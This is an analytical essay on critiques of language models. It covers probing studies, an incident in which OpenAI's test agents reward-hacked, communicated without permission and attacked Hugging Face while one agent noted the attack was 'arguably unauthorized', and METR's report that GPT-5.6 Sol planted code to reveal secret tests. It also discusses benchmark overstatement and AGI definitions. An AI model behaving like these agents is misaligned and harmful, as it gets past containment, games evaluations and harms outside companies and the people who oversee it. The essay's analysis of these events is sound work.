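Researchers can partly test the claim that a model can learn only form by examining the numbers it computes on its way to a prediction. The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a grid and flip each other's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The moves it predicted were almost always legal, but this left open whether it had merely memorised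 common sequences.

To find out, they trained a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers partway through a game which squares were black, white or empty. The probe was right most of the time. This showed that the numbers contained a record of the board, but not that the model used it. So the researchers altered the numbers to match a board on which one disc had changed colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could not occur in a real game. The simplest explanation is that the model computed the state of the board from the moves and used it to predict the next move.

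A defender of the octopus argument can fairly reply that Othello is a closed world, in which the list of moves determines the position of every disc. The word "coconut" doesn't determine what a coconut is in the same way. The Othello experiment therefore refutes the idea that text prediction can only produce shallow statistics, but it doesn't show that a model can connect words to things outside the text.

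The more recent *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) comes closer to Bender and Koller's own definition by looking inside language models for communicative intent, meaning what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish. For example, a woman who tells a chatbot that she has finished her first novel may want comments, or may only want someone to recognise the achievement. The researchers found that a probe could detect such intentions in six models from four families, even when the message did not state them. They also checked that the probe was not simply responding to a warm tone.

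The models often failed to act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, they gave it without unrequested feedback only about 65 percent of the time. When the researchers shifted the models' internal numbers, late in the computation, in the direction that corresponded to the sender's intention, the figure rose to 98 percent and the replies stayed coherent. So the models already contained information that their ordinary replies did not fully use. According to the same paper, it was there from pretraining, when a model only learns to predict text.

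The third step of the argument looks too strong if meaning is a relation between words and what people intend by them, because models evidently learn something about that relation from form alone. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that this should be possible because people write documents for a purpose, so a good way to predict the next word is to infer what kind of person is writing and what that person wants.

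The critics can answer that representing the novelist's wish is very different from having a wish. Andreas himself says that language models are models of intentional communication only "in a specific, narrow sense". In Bender's description of a system "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms", the word "haphazardly" now seems out of date. But none of these experiments tested for feelings, desires or awareness.

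*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the more general problem that an argument against all systems that learn from patterns may rule out too much. Human brains also learn from patterns, in the signals from the eyes and ears. One can reply that these signals come from the world while a model's text comes from people, but those people were mostly writing about the world. The paper allows for positions between mere parroting and full understanding, which seems more promising than arguing over the two extremes.

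### Training on more than text

The argument also applies less directly to current models, because Bender and Koller used "language model" for "any system trained only on the task of string prediction", and developers now add other kinds of training. Eryk Salvaggio, who defends the parrot comparison, explains the most important addition in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Engineers give a model questions with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes out an attempt, and the engineers adjust the model so that text leading to correct answers becomes more likely. In Salvaggio's account, words like "perhaps" become more common because they keep the text going, and longer texts reach the answer more often.

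He accepts that this has changed what models produce, but he says they are still parroting, only from data that engineers have manipulated. He is right that they still choose one word after another, but this tells us little about the computation that picks each word. The Othello experiment suggests that the computation can involve more than recalling old sentences.

The extra training also matters for the claim about contact with the world. If developers reward a model for writing programs that run, it learns from the results of running them and no longer only from prose. This is a little like letting the octopus test coconut catapults. One can still deny that such narrow contact is enough for meaning, but that needs a separate argument, because the 2020 argument doesn't cover this case.

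Whether language models understand anything may not matter much for safety, because a program can be effective without having a mind. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting to win. Many critics agree. Salvaggio thinks that talk of minds makes these systems seem scarier than they are, but that what they do is "still worth worrying about". The parrot argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that a chatbot will come to resent us, but it doesn't address the fear of what a persistent, goal-directed program will do on the open internet.

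### How a mind can take the blame

Second, the critics argue, as the 2023 statement did, that people who see a mind in a machine blame it for what its builders did. Placani treats anthropomorphism as both hype and a fallacy, because it exaggerates what a system can do and distorts moral judgements. A company can gain from both effects, since its product looks more impressive and its own decisions attract less notice.

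The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for this, meaning something that people can blame but that can't itself be held to account. It argues that the more the public discusses what a superintelligent machine might decide, the less it discusses what companies are choosing to do now. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* shows how easily a writer can slip into treating programs as responsible. It asks at the start how we will hold *agents* liable for real damage, although a court can't fine a program. A few lines later it says, more sensibly, that *someone* will have to be liable.

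A company could use language models as an excuse even if they did understand language, so this step doesn't depend on the octopus thought experiment. It does assume that the more people treat a machine as the one who acted, the less they blame its makers. People can blame the machine without blaming its makers any less, so this assumption may be wrong, though it sounds plausible. If a child breaks a window while the babysitter is asleep, for example, most parents will be annoyed with both.

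### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

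Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198. According to METR, the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, not for the answers. They had also misjudged the scoring, so their effort did not improve their results, as OpenAI notes.

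OpenAI names four contributing behaviours. The agents cheated to get a high score (reward hacking), hardly ever gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another. OpenAI also reports failings of its own. It had not applied the protections it uses in its public products, and was not running its monitoring system on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access as early as late May.

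Neither account is complete. OpenAI was investigating itself. The outside team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mostly at one week of activity, and relied heavily on what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure was outside the scope. The two reports still agree on the main facts, many of which are embarrassing to OpenAI, even though it supplied the data.

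### Feelings, messages and civilisations

Dwarkesh Patel, an influential podcaster, retold all this in what he called plain English as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, points out that neither report mentions civilisations. Patel wrote that agents "felt" frustration and "sacrificed" themselves, and he compared one to Alexander the Great. He relied on the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts, in which one agent had written "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." Olson finds no evidence that it felt anything. *Stochastic Parrots* predicted this kind of mistake, in which a reader infers a mind from text that a model produced.

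Patel was not the only one to write about the agents this way. Commenting on a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join in, so that "virtuous agents" could be "honored and remembered". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who objected to the language of Patel's summary but agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things".

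It is just as easy to be wrong when denying that a language model knows something. Before the full reports came out, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. That is also a claim about a mind, and the transcripts don't fit it well. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack on Hugging Face, then gave its goal as a reason to continue. Others called the activity unethical and left.

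The model produced text that correctly described the attack as out of bounds, and in many cases the attack continued anyway. This evidence is useful whether or not the agent *knew* anything, because OpenAI's monitoring checks such text for signs of trouble.

The Indian Express opinion piece *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* objects even to the words "agents" and "messages", because they make the software sound human and exaggerate its abilities. This objection goes too far, since computers have been sending each other messages for decades without anyone thinking they were human. The most important finding was that text from one running copy changed what hundreds of others did, which is hard to report without words like these.

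Salvaggio offers a better correction. The phrase "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 individuals, but he describes them as one model run 1,200 times, so the copies were always likely to reach similar ideas. More than one model took part, though he puts the main model's share at about 95 percent. His name for the result, a "stochastic flock", removes some of the mystery, but a system that can break into another company's servers still needs strong containment.

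### What "rogue" adds and what it hides

Much of the press said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) had the subtitle "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends the word "rogue" without attributing a mind to the agents, because they reached Hugging Face's networks "without the knowledge or approval of any human". In this sense the word adds something true and important, since nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas somebody does choose the target when a criminal uses software to break into a company.

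The foundation also specifies that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers throughout. They had gained access to the internet but had not copied themselves onto it. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), an essay for the news site Zeteo, puts both "rogue" and "escaping" in quotation marks in its standfirst. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, thinks such stories bring companies press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. He has a point about "escaping", which suggests that the models are now at large somewhere. But a story that impresses investors can still be accurate, and outside researchers read the transcripts of this one.

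The word "rogue" obscures how many human decisions led to the attack. OpenAI chose to test how well its models could exploit software, gave them tasks it had never seen any model solve, and left off protections it already had. A ZDNET article, reposted by SoylentNews, calls the attack preventable. It cites Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whose team developed ExploitGym, as saying that the test is meant to run in isolation with tightly restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the company's failure to act in its headline.

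Some critics overcorrect. Cybernetic Forests says that OpenAI turned off *all* the safety mechanisms, while OpenAI describes "reduced safeguards". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but were "not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server. But an agent can be poorly restricted and still be hacking, just as a burglar is still committing burglary when the alarm is off. The missing restrictions explain why the attack was possible, and the model's training may help explain why it happened. OpenAI says that training had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating, which may have made the main model more inclined to try them in the test.

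Avoiding the language of minds does not guarantee accountability either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* sets the BBC's headline, in which OpenAI's AI "went rogue", beside the title of the company's own first statement, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's title doesn't attribute a mind to the AI, but it also omits the attacker and describes the victim as a partner. The BBC's headline at least makes clear whose AI it was. The title of a post by the programmer Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), is both neutral and clear, because it names the company, says what it did, and calls the attack accidental.

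We can describe agent-like behaviour and still hold the company responsible. Salvaggio's phrase for the incident, 'Less "rogue," more "off leash"', shows how. A dog off its leash picks its own targets, and nobody thinks it anthropomorphic to say that it chased a cyclist. We still blame the owner, and more so if the dog had escaped before.

METR also takes this approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether an agent actively deceived people and whether copies of a model colluded, which is the language of agency. METR also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. These questions bear on the company's own conduct, and investigators could hardly answer them without describing what the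 agents had done.

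## The claim that developers overstate what their systems can do

Outsiders can check what a company says about its product's abilities much more easily than they can settle a dispute about minds. The critics' argument that the makers of the largest language models oversell them runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers choose which tests to report and under what conditions to run them.
2. They try several settings and publish the best figure.
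3. They describe the figure in words that the test does not support.
4. Journalists and investors repeat the words and drop the conditions.

The charge that developers overstate what their systems can do depends on whether companies pick flattering figures and then exaggerate their significance. Choosing the tests is not much of a problem on its own, because someone has to do it, and a company would not become more honest by testing its product under conditions no customer will meet.

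### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9 percent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model saturates it by scoring so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, reported the same score alongside one of 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

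ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so Astra's score of 62.7 percent does not mean that it solved 62.7 percent of the games.

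The two scores come from two different harnesses. A language model has no memory between requests, so another program, called the harness, has to show it the state of the game, pass its move to the game, and decide how much of the earlier play to include in the next request. A model may score lower with a harness that keeps less of the earlier play, just as a student would probably do worse in a long exam if she had to hand in her rough working after every question and could keep only a page of notes.

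ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the page of notes. Its Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
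|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7 percent score can be compared with the scores of other companies' models, because all the models play under the same conditions. The 99.9 percent score measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a paying customer gets. It is arguably also the fairer score to compare with people's, since ARC Prize's human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score from now on.

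OpenAI had argued for the more generous conditions five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of that too. Sol therefore kept having to work out the game from scratch. When the staff changed the two settings, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. They also estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent, which qualifies ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of the games.

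This is a good argument for the adapter, but it makes OpenAI's launch table harder to excuse. The table puts Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for the older Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, a rival model from Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness. Unlike Astra, Sol therefore did not keep its rough working. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings, but not that Sol ran without them, even though it had shown in July that those settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the practice games.

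Compared on equal terms, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent. That is still a large improvement, and OpenAI could have advertised it without a footnote. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison, as critics of AI hype would predict.

The complaint about publishing the best of several runs matters much less here. OpenAI states that it reports the highest score from any effort setting, but even the lowest-scoring setting reached 96.7 percent with the adapter. The choice of effort setting changed the score by about three points, while the choice of harness changed it by about 37.

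### Words that outran the numbers

OpenAI's announcement opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but a table further down the page contradicts the claim about intelligence. On a broad index of intelligence from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and slightly ahead of Sol at 60.9.

The announcement has a similar problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent. Because models may have read about old flaws during training, the company also built a test from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. The 100 percent score alone would mislead readers into thinking the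 problem was solved, but it would also be wrong to dismiss the score as memorisation, since Astra did much better on the new test than Sol, which scored 5.5 percent.

The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back within a short time. Claude Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8 to 78 percent, then settled at 83. Sol's figure rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, which reflected a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell.

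Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company reruns a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI gave a milder explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI reversed at least one that favoured itself, so the edits seem at least as likely to be the result of haste as of intent. Chen suggested that companies should say what they changed, which would help in either case.

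The biggest claim was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that saturating it would not prove AGI. It called Astra a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

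The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Brockman's phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" came ahead of a planned stock market listing. The phrase goes beyond the evidence and benefits OpenAI, so it is hype even if Brockman believes it.

### When the test itself is faulty

For years, companies advertised their models' programming skills with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that had serious faults. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a bug report and the unfixed code, then has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

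OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not reliably solve in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

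The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems the engineers examined, all of which a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, and these faults make models look less capable than they are.

A second discovery suggested that scores could also be too high. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems word for word, or the original human fix, so the models must have seen those problems in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to when the real project had introduced it.

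OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable cases at 15 to 24 percent.

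If the broken 30 percent of tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70 percent, so models must have passed some of them. Some were easy to pass because their tests missed incomplete fixes. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. On others, the models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

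These audits support the critics' general distrust of benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence that companies inflate scores on purpose, because some faults raised scores while others lowered them, and OpenAI itself published the faults and retracted its own recommendation. A company that cared only about looking good would presumably have kept quoting the 80 percent figure.

### Three answers about GPT-5.6 Sol

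Sometimes even an independent tester with a sound method can't produce a usable number. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). For example, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

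The result depends on how one marks these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. Both figures came from the same tests, so an advertiser could have quoted the highest and a sceptic the lowest. METR endorsed none of the figures as a robust measurement, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

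METR's usual rule makes sense for a customer, who wants to know whether the model will do the job as asked. But the attempts METR marks as failures are still evidence of ability. Finding a hidden answer key takes skill, and the security team at Hugging Face might care more about that skill than about the task the model avoided.

METR's evaluation was not fully independent. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

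### Anthropic's enzyme

Claims of scientific discovery are harder to check than test scores, because there is no answer key. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

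About 950 agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, had searched genetic databases for 21 hours. They were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for such an enzyme.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He said he had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper on the systems. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes messages and figures that seem to confirm this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco,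 told the reporters that many people in the field knew about the systems.

The novelty of the discovery is disputed. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company claimed to have discovered only the repeats and an accompanying protein. Mestre says his group found those more than a year ago. Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system. Both statements can be true if Mestre's group found them first but Anthropic published first.

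Whether Claude worked on its own is less clear. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN he cannot show that the company took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that the search involved more human knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

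Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes, gave the agents five examples, and did the laboratory experiments. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas says four of the six people behind the work are senior molecular biologists. But Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Anthropic has not described the exact prompts it used, and publishing them would largely settle how much the agents did on their own.

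The weakest part of the announcement was the suggested use for the enzyme system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected it could be "a new gene editing mechanism". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he called the finding "preliminary" in a speech to the UN Security Council the same day. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results do not demonstrate gene editing. Shares in gene-editing companies fell despite Amodei's careful hedging.

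Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw "a real shift" in how the agents had taken a broad instruction and judged for themselves what was interesting. The modest claim that Claude picked out something experts think is worth pursuing therefore looks sound, but Anthropic's headline, "Claude discovers a novel enzyme system", went further.

### How far the scores rose anyway

The same benchmarks also provide strong evidence that progress in AI is more than a matter of presentation. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Less than six months later, Astra reached 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, without the memory features that OpenAI had asked for, so a switch to a more favorable harness cannot explain the rise.

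ARC Prize is not an easy judge either. Before the launch, its staff expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI to solve a new game, even when the AI eventually solved it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong along with the scores.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, went the same way. The best model solved about 5 percent of them at the launch in July 2025, and in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent. After Astra had also solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, Epoch declared the set saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

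The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, a larger share than in either programming benchmark. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model as good as Astra would still have scored over 50 percent rather than 5 percent.

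A proof is better evidence than any score, because mathematicians can check it whichever harness produced it. For over a decade, the best result on the spacing of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. OpenAI then published a proof that lowers it to 186, and says Astra "helped" to establish it. "Helped" leaves unclear how much of the work Astra did, so the proof is better evidence for the mathematical result than for Astra's ability to work independently.

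Experts have also underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of the error the critics worry about. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If benchmark scores exaggerate ability, as the programming audits suggest, experts may still be right about what AI is good for, but that wouldn't make their forecasts of the scores more accurate.

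### Code that nobody downloads

Even a fair score on a sound test is a poor measure of how much useful work people get done with a model. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on software development, and MIT Sloan (2026) described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

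A company could truthfully advertise that programmers produce nearly three times as much code with its tools. Most managers would take this to mean nearly three times as much software, which is far from true. Critics can fairly say that hype about productivity works this way, because an advertisement can mislead even if every number in it is accurate.

But 30 percent more releases is a large effect by ordinary standards. Releases may lag because people still have to review and test the code, and companies could get better at that. Downloads also depend on how many programs people want, and people have limited time to use software, however good it is. The study is about as strong a piece of evidence against the claim that AI coding tools achieve nothing as it is against the advertisement.

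### Where the exaggeration lies

In these cases, the published numbers were mostly real, but companies exaggerated through the comparisons they made or the conclusions they drew. OpenAI compared a model that had its memory features with one that did not, and Brockman drew conclusions about general intelligence from puzzle games. Anthropic called a search "autonomous" although its scientists had chosen what to look for. Claims like these tend to become more exaggerated because no test can easily refute them. Others could check the 99.9 percent score on a second harness and correct it the day it appeared, but they could not test "Welcome to the AGI era" this way.

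The dismissals that failed were mostly predictions that models would stay bad at something. In July 2026, OpenAI itself described GPT-5.5 as barely able to play ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who took that as a permanent limit would have been wrong by September. The objection that models have only memorised the answers has held up better, since it was partly true of SWE-bench Verified. But memorisation does not explain how Astra learned games that came without instructions, or how it exploited software flaws that were at most three months old.

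## The claim that artificial general intelligence is neither defined nor near

When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed everyone to the "AGI era" in September 2026, nobody could prove him wrong, because he hadn't said what would count as AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Critics make two complaints about announcements like this. One is that AGI has no agreed meaning, so nobody can test a claim that it has arrived. The other is that AGI is still a long way off. These complaints are slightly in tension, because anyone who says AGI is far away must have some idea of what it is.

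### Who gains from a vague goal

Bender and Hanna make the harshest form of the conceptual complaint. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'* (2025), an extract from their book, they examine Microsoft researchers' definition of intelligence in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the GPT-4 paper that the pause letter cited. An early version of that paper took its definition from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. When Bender and Hanna pointed this out, the researchers removed the citation and the definition.

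Bender and Hanna conclude that nobody can measure general intelligence and that the attempt is racist and ableist at its core. The episode is embarrassing for the Microsoft team, who had no other source for the central term in their title. But the history of IQ testing matters less if one defines AGI by the work it can do, because a firm can want software to do its accounts without believing that accountants should be ranked by a single number.

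Bender and Hanna also say that the idea attracts money. Venture capitalists put $41.5 billion into generative AI firms in 2023. Many may only have been following a trend, but Bender and Hanna describe Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen as believers who are rich enough to set the agenda.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, focuses more on policy. It describes a "mythology" in which AGI is so abstract and so absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate against climate change. By this reasoning, we should build more data centres and let AGI find the answer. The institute complains that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the fixes would work.

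It adds that a goal that seems close keeps money flowing into computing power, which favours the few companies that already control most of it, and gives governments an excuse to wait. There is a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a programme for general advances in AI, which also relied on more computing power and data and failed by its own standards.

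*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* explains why investors might prefer a vague goal. Venture capital firms bet on volatile young companies, hoping for enormous returns. The promise of a machine that will supposedly do anything can survive repeated disappointments, whereas a narrowly defined product can visibly fail. Shifting dates also help, because AGI can seem close enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to have to deliver it yet. In September 2024 Sam Altman spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and in January 2025 he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Three months later the company raised up to $40 billion. The paper argues that the promise of AGI also steers governments, through talk of an arms race with China and projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan that President Trump endorsed.

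These accounts explain who gains from a vague word, but they don't show how much of the money depends on it. OpenAI also had a very popular product in 2025, ChatGPT, and an investor could have wanted a share of its future earnings without having any opinion about AGI.

### One model, five verdicts

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that meaning through the two companies' announcements. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its rights once AGI arrived, so they needed a more precise definition.

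In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved it when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder confirms that they dropped the AGI clause from their agreement in April 2026.

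Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the AGI era a little over four months later. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This supports the critics. Outsiders would have had to check a declaration that had legal consequences, but Brockman could announce the era without that check because those consequences were gone.

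Researchers have tried to define AGI more exactly. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked systems that can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system is "emerging" AGI if it does about as well as an unskilled person and "competent" AGI if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and there are three higher levels. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each worth 10 percent of the score. The most demanding definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

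The table applies these definitions to GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Brockman's remark.

| Definition | What a system must do | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Probably not |
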